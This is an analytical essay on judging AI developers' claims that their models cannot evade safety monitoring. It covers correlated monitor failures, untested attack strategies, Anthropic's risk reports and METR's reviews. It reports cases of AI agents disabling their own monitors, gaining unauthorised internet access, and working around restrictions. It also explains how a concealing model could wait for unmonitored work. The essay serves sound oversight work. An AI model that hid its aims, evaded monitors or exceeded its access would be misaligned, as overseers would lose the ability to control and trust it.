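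Clymer and colleagues recommend expanding a model's use in small steps, so that staff can see its rate of misbehaviour rising before it becomes dangerous. This works for scattered lapses but would not reveal a model that behaved well until it had a good opportunity, and they warn that failures that happen together may come without any earlier sign. Balesni and colleagues would also restrict how far the model can adapt to its safeguards, though an agent that remembers nothing about how the company works is less useful to it.

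### When the monitor and the model fail together

Developers often combine several safeguards and multiply their error rates. If one monitor misses 1% of attempts and a second misses 1% of those, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But if the second monitor misses half of what the first one misses, one attempt in 200 gets past both, which is 50 times as many. Clymer and colleagues compare this redundancy to a car with an independent brake on each wheel, so that one snapped cable does little harm. The design is much less reassuring if all four cables might share a manufacturing defect.

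AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and finds that this happens substantially more often with accurate models and with models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, even after adjusting for accuracy. Both results come from tests on ordinary questions, not from attempts to get past a monitor, so they don't show how often a monitor would fail. They are still a reason to worry when a company uses one of its own models to monitor its newest one, which is the usual arrangement and the one used in Anthropic's hidden-task tests.

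The evidence that monitors read matters, as does how the company trained them. Monitors that rely on the same evidence can fail together, according to *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026). The paper also cautions, "Every zero bounds only the attacks we ran," which applies to any red team's result.

Clymer and colleagues suggest training monitors on different data so that they make different mistakes, and think that a developer could easily check whether this had worked. Getting monitors to make different mistakes may be harder than they expected if capable models converge on the same errors despite different training data. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends several layers of monitoring "that hopefully have uncorrelated failure modes". A safety case needs evidence that the failures are uncorrelated, such as the share of one monitor's misses that the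 next one catches. Some safeguards, such as a fixed rule that denies access to a server, are less likely to share an AI monitor's errors because they do not depend on anyone's judgement of what the model is doing.

A monitor might let harm through on purpose as well as by mistake, so the narrow claim needs the argument for the monitor's trustworthiness that Clymer and colleagues require. The developer made the narrow claim because it could not prove that its model was trustworthy, and now it has to prove that the monitor is. If the developer trusts the monitor because of its training, a reviewer should ask why the same reason doesn't apply to the model.

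A good reason to trust a monitor is that it is too weak to scheme. This replaces the claim that the monitor is trustworthy with a second inability claim, which is easier to defend for a small, old model. But such a monitor may also be easier to fool, so the developer has to choose between a monitor it can trust and one that can follow what the model it monitors is doing.

Another answer is to stop relying on the monitor's good behaviour. Dassanayake and colleagues mention letting the red team replace both the monitor and the working model with hostile substitutes. If human review and access restrictions still prevent the harm, the developer doesn't need to claim that the monitor is trustworthy. This is a severe test, and a company that depends mainly on AI monitors would probably fail it.

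### Counting the strategies nobody tested

A developer can include its doubts about coverage in the estimate. Suppose the red team's best strategy succeeds 1% of the time, and the developer is 95% confident that the model has nothing better. Suppose also that, if the red team did miss a better strategy, it would succeed 20% of the time. The total chance of success is:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 0.95% + 1% = 1.95%

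About half of the risk comes from strategies that nobody tested. A developer that reported only the 1% would be leaving that half out.

The 95% here is a judgement about how well the red team can think of attack strategies, not the confidence level of a statistical upper bound. Running the same strategies more times would not change that judgement.

The developer can reduce the total in three ways:

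| Change | Tested part | Untested part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 1% | 1.95% |
| Halve the success rate of the tested strategy | 0.475% | 1% | 1.475% |
| Halve the chance that the red team missed a better one | 0.975% | 0.5% | 1.475% |
| Halve the success rate of the missed strategy | 0.95% | 0.5% | 1.45% |

The three improvements are worth almost the same, but only the first would show up in a repeat of the test. A developer that judges its progress by test scores will therefore tend to neglect the other two. Even if the developer reduced the success rate of the tested strategy to zero, a risk of 1% would remain. To reduce the success rate of a missed strategy, the developer needs safeguards that work without recognising what the model is trying to do, such as removing access that the model doesn't need.

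The calculation is weak because nobody has measured the 5% or the 20%. If a missed strategy were certain to succeed, the total would be 5.95%. The developer should publish both guesses so readers can substitute their own.

New testers can provide some evidence about the 5%. A METR tester spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a personal blog post about the company's report. The earlier search was therefore incomplete, though this doesn't show whether any of the new weaknesses was more serious than those already known.

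Two red teams working separately would provide a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many they catch twice, and the same method works for weaknesses. If one team finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 25 (20 × 15 / 12). The teams have found 23 of them, so about two remain. If only five are on both lists, the estimated total is 60, and the teams have found half. The estimate will be too low if the teams think alike, as people with the same training often do, and it would not include weaknesses that only the model would find.

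## Read the claim in published risk reports

A developer's risk report is often the only record outsiders have of how the company has dealt with these doubts. Anthropic has published a series of these reports since October 2025. Each contains some form of the narrow inability claim, but the reports differ in how they word it and how much they rely on it.

| Report | What Anthropic claims the model cannot do | What Anthropic infers from this |
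|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Reliably carry out complex sabotage without leaving evidence | Staff would have noticed attempts. |
| February 2026 | Hide misaligned goals from the tests meant to reveal them | The clean test results are believable. |
| April 2026 | Conceal misaligned goals reliably across heavy use | An attempt is unlikely, and so is its success. |
| August 2026 | Intentionally undermine the company's oversight to any great extent | Most of the other claims in the report hold. |

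A reader can work backwards from the final rating, asking at each step what would change if the model were good at hiding its behavior.

The ratings concern sabotage, which for Anthropic means an AI using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic's February report gives priority to sabotage that could raise that risk by, for example, 50% or more. If the chance of catastrophe were otherwise 4%, such sabotage would make it at least 6%. The rating "very low" describes the risk of the sabotage, not of the catastrophe, and has no number attached.

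Anthropic began writing these reports before its policy required them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) present the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for possible future obligations. Anthropic (2023) explains why it continued in the 10 February 2026 entry of its running log of policy changes. At the time, the policy required a case addressing the risks of misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automated research. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but found that judgement more subjective than it liked. It had therefore committed to writing a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold.

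### An argument from clumsiness

In the pilot, which covers Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) made three claims. The model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially when it had to work alone for more than tens of minutes. On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when testers told it to. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across interactions.

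The claim about Opus 4 covering its tracks is the one that concerns safeguards, and it relied heavily on the model's general unreliability. Anthropic reasoned that an error-prone model would bungle complicated sabotage often enough for staff to notice, even with fairly simple monitoring. By April 2026, the company described Claude Mythos Preview as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at tasks that would take a specialist hours or days. Anyone who finds the pilot cited in support of a newer model should check how much of the argument depended on Opus 4's unreliability.

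The argument was about long, complicated plans, so it gave less reassurance about single acts. Of the pilot's nine pathways to harm, Anthropic was least able to rule out the model leaking its secrets to damage the company, although it also considered that pathway the furthest from a catastrophe.

In the pilot, Anthropic states how much reassurance about each pathway comes from each of four sources: the model's limited abilities, its goals, the company's chances of detecting and stopping it, and anything specific to the pathway. This layout is useful because a reader who distrusts one source can discount it and see how much reassurance is left.

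Anthropic also asked whether the model could have faked the evidence for each claim. To fake an inability to hide what it was doing, Opus 4 would have had to recognise the tests and decide to think aloud about its secret task, without revealing that decision in its written reasoning. Anthropic thought this very unlikely, but disclosed that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in that reasoning. This weakens the argument, because the written reasoning is one of the main places Anthropic expected to find signs of deceit.

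METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines the conclusions that the risk from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low and that the assessment would also apply to future models within a stated scope. That narrow scope excluded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic expected that models in the relatively near future might be able to deliberately subvert many of its tests and safeguards.

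### What METR accepted and what it doubted

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, makes four general claims, which also appear in the company's wider risk report for that month. METR reviewed two versions of the *Sabotage Risk Report* and recommends its review of the first, the version it originally received (METR, 2026). The ratings below come from its review of the second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

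| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Its training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals. | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from that assessment. | Significant issues | Uncertain |
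| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult while the safeguards are in place. | Significant issues | Agrees |

The claim about ambitious harm is closest to the narrow inability claim, because it specifies that the safeguards are in place. The claim about hiding goals has the same form, but the model would have to defeat an assessment that consists of simulated scenarios, monitoring, external tests and studies of the model's internal workings.

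METR could easily agree that the assessment found no evidence, because that claim only describes what Anthropic's testers saw. The same claim could be true of a dangerous model that hid its goals well. Anthropic can conclude that there was probably nothing to find only if the model could not have hidden its goals, and METR was unsure about that.

METR's doubts came partly from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. METR expected that models could recognise Anthropic's scenarios as artificial, even though Anthropic generated many of the prompts afresh for each run. Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this recognition affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of some mild misconduct that the assessment had missed, which made it more plausible that it had missed other, perhaps worse, things.

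The other main objection was that Anthropic had provided very little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. It relied mainly on a small staff survey, which METR did not expect to catch worrying new abilities reliably. It had made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks and had not used strong methods, such as fine-tuning, to test how well the model could disguise its reasoning.

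Some of METR's minor objections would apply to many safety cases. Anthropic never specified, even roughly, how often a model would have to misbehave for the company to conclude that the model had dangerous goals. Without such a standard, almost any result can seem compatible with safety. Anthropic also told METR privately that there were methodological problems in Anthropic's hidden-task experiments, and that the model had probably done worse than the published score indicated. This made METR slightly less worried about that score but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

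METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It fully agreed with Anthropic about five of the eight pathways and mostly agreed about the other three: widespread holding back on safety research, poisoned training data and tampering with government decisions. But its confidence rested partly on the fact that Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability.

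A developer first needs the narrow claim when it starts using a model internally, before it has that evidence. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, so METR's agreement applies to a later and better-informed decision than the one Anthropic first had to make.

### Separate estimates that share evidence

In April 2026 Anthropic reorganised the argument for Mythos Preview around separate estimates of whether the model would attempt harm and whether an attempt would succeed. The two estimates are not independent, because Anthropic used its tests of covert capabilities, meaning the model's ability to undermine oversight intentionally, in both. A model good at concealment could have passed the alignment tests while hiding its aims, and could also get harmful actions past the monitors.

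Take a developer that is 90% confident that its model is bad at concealment. If that is right, it puts the chance of an attempt at 1% and the chance that an attempt succeeds at 5%. If it is wrong, the chances are 10% and 50%. On average, the chance of an attempt is 1.9% and the chance of success is 9.5%, and multiplying these gives a risk of about 0.18%. But the correct calculation keeps the two cases apart:

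0.9 × 1% × 5% + 0.1 × 10% × 50% ≈ 0.55%

The risk is three times the product of the averages, and more than 90% of it comes from the case where the model is good at concealment. Before multiplying a developer's two estimates, a reader should ask whether one mistake could have made both too low.

### The August argument and what depends on Claim 1

Anthropic's August report, on Mythos 5 and Model 2, sets out the argument more formally. It divides the total risk from misalignment into five parts:

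R = R(known) + R(pervasive) + R(context-dependent) + R(other pathways) + R(engineered)

Known misalignment is misconduct that Anthropic has reason to expect from its models. Pervasive misalignment is unknown to the company but would show up across a broad range of situations. Context-dependent misalignment is also unknown, but would show up only in situations narrow enough for testing to miss. "Other pathways" covers routes to harm outside the eight that Anthropic lists. "Engineered" covers misalignment that a person or another AI put into the model on purpose.

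For known, pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic then breaks down the risk in the same way:

risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

As thezvi points out, these equations are accounting identities. They hold whether the risk is high or low, so the argument that it is low has to come from eight numbered claims. Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, supports most of the others. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of them would fail if Claim 1 were false. Following each argument back to its evidence gives a rough idea of the damage:

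| Claim | What is lost if Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low. | Some support. The misconduct is on record, but Anthropic may have misread the motive behind it. |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. | Most support. Clean results from tests and from earlier models would mean much less. |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low. | Most support, for the same reason. Anthropic was already less confident in this claim than in Claim 3. |
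| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. | The step from repeated attempts to detection. |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. | Most support, because staff cannot respond to something they have not detected. |
| 7. The eight pathways are sufficient for assessing the risk. | The list survives, but not the assurance that Anthropic would catch a model using one of them. |
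| 8. Risk from engineered misalignment is low. | Less than for most of the others. The argument is largely about what people could do and would want to do. |

In Claim 5, about preventing harm, one failed step can undo the argument even if the others are sound. Anthropic reasons that a model would need several attempts to cause a catastrophe, that many of these would happen where the company monitors, that it would detect at least one, and that it would then act in time. If a model needs ten attempts and the company has an independent 30% chance of detecting each, the chance of detecting at least one is about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the model hides its actions well enough to lower the chance to 1% per attempt, the company has less than a 10% chance of detecting any of them. The model would still need ten attempts and the company would still be ready to act, but the company probably wouldn't know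 that it needed to.

An error in Claim 1 would distort the risk estimate most for unknown pervasive misalignment. Anthropic relies on Claim 3 to justify a low estimate of the chance of misalignment, and on Claim 6 to lower its estimate of the share of harm that gets through. Both claims depend on Claim 1, so if the models are good at concealment, both estimates are too low, and the errors compound because Anthropic multiplies the two estimates together.

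Claim 1 is also much less precise than a narrow inability claim should be. It covers all the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain its models instead of naming particular safeguards, and it leaves "strong" undefined. A covert ability too weak to undermine the company's oversight in general might still be enough for one pathway.

### When a clean record is evidence

Much of this argument relies on Anthropic having looked for serious hidden misconduct and found none. That is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic would have found any that existed.

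Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks, that a model has dangerous hidden aims, and let *d* be the chance that looking would reveal them. If the search finds nothing, and would never raise a false alarm, the chance that the model has such aims is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10%, a search that finds nothing reduces the chance of hidden aims to about 1% if it would find such aims 90% of the time, but only to about 9% if it would find them 10% of the time. The company learns almost nothing from the weaker search.

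The developer may not know which kind of search it has carried out. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the search would succeed 90% of the time, and a 20% chance that the model could hide everything, the estimate is about 3%. Searching for longer would help only if the model is bad at concealment, so the estimate could not fall below about 2%, however long the search continued without finding anything.

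The reasoning becomes circular when a developer uses the clean record to show that the model is bad at concealment. The record is evidence of good conduct only if the model could not have hidden bad conduct, so it cannot also prove that the model lacked that ability. In April, Anthropic accepted part of this point, writing that a model might decide it could not risk being caught, and then do nothing harmful, or nothing that anyone would notice for many months. That model's good record would not be enough evidence of good aims.

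A record can also be clean because nobody was monitoring the model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* discusses an unmonitored agent that deleted many computing jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent made an honest mistake but has no monitoring record to check. So *d* depends on how much of the model's work the company monitors, as well as on how good the model is at hiding.

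To avoid circular reasoning, Anthropic needs evidence about concealment other than an uneventful record. Its main evidence of this kind comes from tests in which it tells a model to conceal something and the model fails. According to thezvi, the August evidence covers four skills: reasoning without writing the reasoning down, leaving things out of written reasoning, disguising actions, and acting only on selected occasions. The models were poor at all of them. Seeing a model try to conceal something and fail is much better evidence than never having seen it try.

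The argument can still become circular again if the model is sandbagging. In the pilot, Anthropic gave two good reasons to doubt that Opus 4 was faking its general unreliability. Anthropic had trained it hard to perform well, and that training would be difficult to resist. Faking would also have been self-defeating, because Anthropic gives an unreliable model less work and less access.

Neither reason applies as well to concealment. Developers do not normally train models to be good at hiding things, so a model that pretended to be bad at it would not have to resist its training. A model that seems bad at hiding things is also likely to gain trust and access. A developer that reuses the pilot's reasoning for covert capabilities should explain why it still holds.

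Evidence from inside the model is therefore especially valuable, because it doesn't depend on what the model reveals in its behavior. In April, Anthropic described its studies of recent models' internal workings as reassuring but limited in amount. thezvi also finds the August evidence of this kind somewhat reassuring. In the August report, Anthropic still lists as a concern that it may have misjudged its models' covert capabilities.

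### Why the rating rose to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported. The most important incident was a test by AISI in which Mythos 5, with internet access and without its normal safeguards, took potentially harmful action against real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its report.

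Anthropic also wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it chose the higher rating out of caution because it had become less certain. This is reasonable, because new incidents can lower a company's confidence in an argument before anyone has worked out which step is wrong. The incidents also seem more relevant to what the models are willing to do than to how well they can hide it, so they could justify a higher rating even if Claim 1 is true.

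thezvi objects that "very low" was never available. Anthropic's Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Either Anthropic worded Claim 8 loosely, or the rating should have been at least "low" without any incidents. Readers can make this check on any report that adds up several risks, even if the company gives no numbers.

Ratings can also change after publication. In August, Anthropic raised its February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon from "very low" to "low" after discovering that some of its safeguards had been off for about eleven months on part of its traffic. It had based the February rating on the assumption that they were working.

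### Would Anthropic have noticed?

thezvi thinks that Claim 1 is probably true for now, if "covert" has its ordinary meaning, but disputes how much it can support. Anthropic argues that its monitoring would reveal models that were behaving badly on a large scale. thezvi replies that in one of Anthropic's own evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 runs, and the company did not notice until it carried out a large retrospective review.

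Another objection from thezvi is that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is about as dangerous as pervasive misalignment, and possibly more so. Anthropic treats it as less worrying. But the context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it has a great deal to gain. Tests would then rarely reveal the misalignment, even though it would be common when it mattered.

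thezvi also doubts that a warning would stand out. Anthropic's models already misbehave in ways that the company knows about and tolerates, such as working around obstacles to finish a task. If the early signs of something worse looked similar, staff could detect them and still not realise what they had found. This is probably the most damaging objection to Claim 5, because it applies even if the monitoring works and the model hides nothing.

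Another objection is that Anthropic concentrates on deliberate harm. thezvi concluded from recent failures at OpenAI that a model can do serious damage incidentally while pursuing another goal, including to the process that trains later models. Anthropic's April assessment did include harm that is a side effect of a misaligned action, but it excluded honest mistakes. A claim about covert capabilities gives little assurance that a model won't cause harm openly and faster than anyone can respond.

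thezvi had expected Anthropic's best arguments to be stronger, and came away from the August arguments slightly less confident that the risk was low and inclined to rate it "medium". The report does not strictly define these ratings, so the gap between "low" and "medium" may be smaller than it sounds.

Anthropic's best reply, in its April assessment, is that a model that could hide dangerous aims perfectly is unlikely to appear without warning. Less skilled models with similar aims should come first, and they should sometimes fail in ways that people notice. This reply holds as long as someone notices at least one such failure over an enormous amount of use. The 141,006 runs are therefore not a decisive counterexample, because although Anthropic had failed to look, it found what the models had done once it did.

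The reply is weaker if abilities improve in large jumps. Anthropic acknowledged that the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than those between earlier releases, so it gave less weight to its experience with older models. thezvi expects tipping points, because a model that understands the consequences of getting caught has no reason to try a strategy until it might work. Developers would then get no warning from a series of failed attempts. Anthropic is also concerned that abilities and inclinations could change suddenly as models grow.

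Some warning signs may already have appeared. In April, Anthropic reported that earlier versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, actively obscured what they were doing. This shows that the company can catch some concealment, but it is also roughly what an intermediate failure would look like. The April assessment has a section on observations that could change the company's view of the risk, and a reviewer can compare these with what Anthropic has observed since.

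### Claims about other developers' models

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro depends directly on an inability claim, so its argument fails if that claim fails. Anthropic uses its models' weakness at concealment as one premise, alongside evidence about the models' aims and the company's safeguards. Anthropic would still have some arguments left if that premise failed, but its reliance on Claim 1 is harder to see because so many of its other arguments use the claim.

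OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* is a policy proposal, so a reader cannot compare it with Anthropic's Claim 1, which is an assertion about particular models.

URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) summarizes a pilot assessment in which METR examined whole companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR tried to determine whether AI agents inside these companies could set up rogue deployments, in which the agents would keep running without the company's permission.

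URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) reports that METR found the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. The limit on robustness is a narrow inability claim made by an outsider. It is compatible with Anthropic's position, because the pathway in Anthropic's reports is a persistent rogue deployment, not a brief one. But the finding is about the agents these companies were using in February and March 2026, before Mythos 5 or Model 2.

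METR also left out indirect ways of undermining human control, which probably include several of Anthropic's other pathways, such as corrupting safety research or the training data of future models. METR's finding therefore provides little evidence for or against Anthropic's claims about those pathways, where the damage might not appear until a later model.

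## Keep the claim current and have it checked

Any narrow inability claim can go out of date, as METR's finding did. A company that does much of its work with AI may change the model, the setting and the safeguards within weeks.

### What ends the claim

The claim lapses with each new model, because nobody has yet measured how well that model can get past the safeguards. A reviewer should ask for the exact version in use, the date staff began using it, and the results of a control evaluation of that version. Companies often use a model for weeks before outsiders hear of it. Delaney and colleagues point out that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

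They recommend that a developer write a new risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Anthropic's policy gives the company longer, requiring it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed publicly. A reviewer needs the dates of both the first use and the determination, because the 30 days start with the determination.

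Wider access can invalidate the claim even if the model stays the same. If an agent that could only propose code is later allowed to merge it, the agent can use new strategies that the red team may never have tested. Useful evidence would include two permission lists, one from the day of the test and one from today, with an explanation of every difference. The reviewer should also compare the current number of agents and users with the forecast the developer used in its estimate.

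Changes to a safeguard are harder for outsiders to follow. Under its policy, Anthropic either keeps its practices in line with its latest risk report or tracks noteworthy deviations and reports them, generally in a later risk report. Those reports come out every three to six months, so a reader could keep relying on a safeguard for months after it changed. A reviewer with private access should ask for a log of changes since the test, and for a new test after any change that might lower the detection rate.

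Staff could become less careful without any such log showing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cases in which human reviewers dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Reassessing a sample of dismissed alerts is a good way for the claim's reviewer to check for this.

The claim also fails wherever the company uses the model without monitoring it. Suppose an attempt succeeds 1% of the time where the monitor is running and 50% of the time where it isn't. Even if the monitor covers 95% of the model's work, the figure to compare with the limit is 50%, because a model that could tell when it was being monitored would wait for unmonitored work before making an attempt.

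The reviewer should therefore ask for an inventory of every place the model runs, including evaluations, training runs and any versions without the usual safety filters. The developer should compile it from records of computing use, because the monitoring system's own records would leave out the uses that the system never covered.

The claim no longer stands if an incident contradicts one of the argument's assumptions, even if nobody was harmed. Before overhauling its training systems in April 2026, Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. The company tries hard to avoid such training because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Any safety case that relied on a monitor reading that reasoning would then have needed new evidence that the affected models still reasoned openly.

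A reviewer should ask for all incidents, including those the company considered harmless, and ask which premise each one bears on. The reviewer should also ask how the company discovered each incident, because one that the monitor caught within minutes is some evidence that the monitor works, while one that staff found by chance months later is evidence that it doesn't.

### Defeated safeguards and absent ones

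After an incident, the developer has to establish what happened to each safeguard, because the implications differ.

| What happened | What it implies for the claim | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard was running and the model got past it. | The estimated success rate may be too low. | Add the strategy to the red team's tests and measure again. |
| The model switched it off or weakened it. | The model can alter its own safeguards, which the argument may have assumed it could not. | Remove that ability, or show that the other safeguards are enough. |
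| People had switched it off on purpose. | The claim does not cover that use. | Make a separate case for that use, with other safeguards. |
| It was missing by mistake. | The developer did not know where its safeguards were running. | Check every other place where it relied on the same assumption. |

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no "satisfying explanation".

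The motive matters a great deal for estimating how likely an attempt is, but much less for the narrow claim, which covers every strategy open to the model. If an agent can weaken its monitor by misunderstanding something, a hostile agent could do so deliberately. The cases therefore contradict any premise that the agents cannot alter the systems that check them. A claim that also relies on other safeguards can still hold if those would prevent the harm.

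OpenAI is trying to make monitoring harder for its models to disable, and is developing tests of whether they tend to evade it. Only the harder-to-disable monitoring would directly support a narrow inability claim, because the tests measure what a model is inclined to do. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Whatever the reason in each case, any later harm from that software would have happened with a safeguard absent, so one sequence of events can belong in two rows of the table.

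Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in some cases working around a restriction. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Many of the restrictions were not designed to contain a hostile model, so the cases are weak evidence about Anthropic's monitoring. They are stronger evidence against assuming that a model will stop when it meets an obstacle. A safety case that needs this assumption relies on the model's trustworthiness.

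Safeguards were absent in two sets of incidents from earlier in the year. One was the AISI test that contributed to Anthropic's higher risk rating in August. Mythos 5 acted beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI deliberately ran the test without the usual cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show that the model could defeat them. But a rate of about 21% should make a developer less willing to assume that harmful attempts are rare, at least when the model is pursuing a narrow goal in a test like this.

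The other set is more worrying for a narrow claim. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Here, too, the testers had left the cyber safeguards off on purpose. They relied on isolation to make the test safe and told the models that there was no internet access, but nobody knew that a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

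### How Anthropic changed its monitoring

Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The company had watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. On 31 August, Anthropic announced several changes in response to the summer's incidents.

Anthropic had built a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, and was building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. It asked outside testers to verify before every evaluation that their environments were isolated, and to monitor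 the runs live.

The company adapted the classifier for use in training so that models would have no incentive to learn to evade it. This is a sensible precaution, because if a monitor's outputs affect a model's rewards, the model can learn what the monitor misses. The monitor's earlier test results would then be too optimistic.

These changes came before the October report about websites. After that report, the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Removing access is probably more dependable than improving monitoring.

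All of these changes seem likely to reduce the risk, but they also mean that Anthropic's August risk report no longer accurately describes its safeguards. A safety case that cites the new classifier needs to give that classifier's own detection rate. It should also specify which internal uses fall outside "most".

### Who checks the claim

Anthropic discovered one of the four cybersecurity incidents only because it was preparing for outside review. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a group of tests with internet access. Staff found these tests in August while assembling transcripts for METR.

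Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, but finding all four doesn't alone rule out a search that misses about half of such incidents. A search that caught only 47% of them would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four (0.47⁴). All four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, and may have been unusually similar to one another.

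Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can also request a review.

The requirement comes late for a narrow inability claim, because Anthropic needed that claim months before it considered the research threshold met. METR reviewed some of Anthropic's reports in the meantime, although the policy did not require this. Even Anthropic's November statement that it had met the threshold may not satisfy the first condition, because the statement was not about a particular model.

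In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund criticise the conditions as narrow. Writing about an earlier version of the policy, they object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic answers that no well-established organisations exist to do this kind of review. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create them, for example by committing to work with them. That seems right, since few people would set up such an organisation unless they expected it to get work.

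Anthropic chooses the reviewers, after consulting its board and with the trust's approval. Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and must have reasons to be candid. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers can't have a financial stake in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but reviewers still have an incentive to please a company that will choose the next reviewer. Requiring the trust's approval may reduce that incentive.

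The reviewers see the risk report with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect the company's legal rights. They assess whether it contains enough information and how good its reasoning is, and identify where they disagree and how the company could reduce the risk. They may publish their criticisms but not confidential information.

Two details could limit what the reviewers learn. In its policy, Anthropic promises them the report and, less firmly, some time for follow-up questions, but not the underlying logs, which are often what matters for a narrow claim. Anthropic may also divide the report among several reviewers by expertise. One reviewer might accept that the monitoring is adequate for a model that is bad at concealment, while another, who never saw the monitoring section, doubts that the model is bad at concealment.

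Outside reviewers may also be commenting on a decision that Anthropic has already made. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a report before it goes to the board and the trust. Reviewers receive it within a week of that, and the company asks for their public comments within another 30 days. Anthropic intends to work towards completing reviews before the board and trust consider the report, and may later require this.

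About once a year, the company also has an outside party check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A company could pass that check even if its estimate of the risk were badly wrong.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

Critics need to know where a safeguard fails, but the same information could help people or the model itself get past it. If a weakness is published, the model might come across it in its training data or while doing research for its users.

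Delaney and colleagues would divide the information by threat. They consider evidence about AI misbehaviour suitable for a public summary. They would give regulators the details of defences against malicious employees in a confidential annex, because such employees could use those details as a guide. The division is practical but imperfect, since the same access restriction may stop both an employee and a model.

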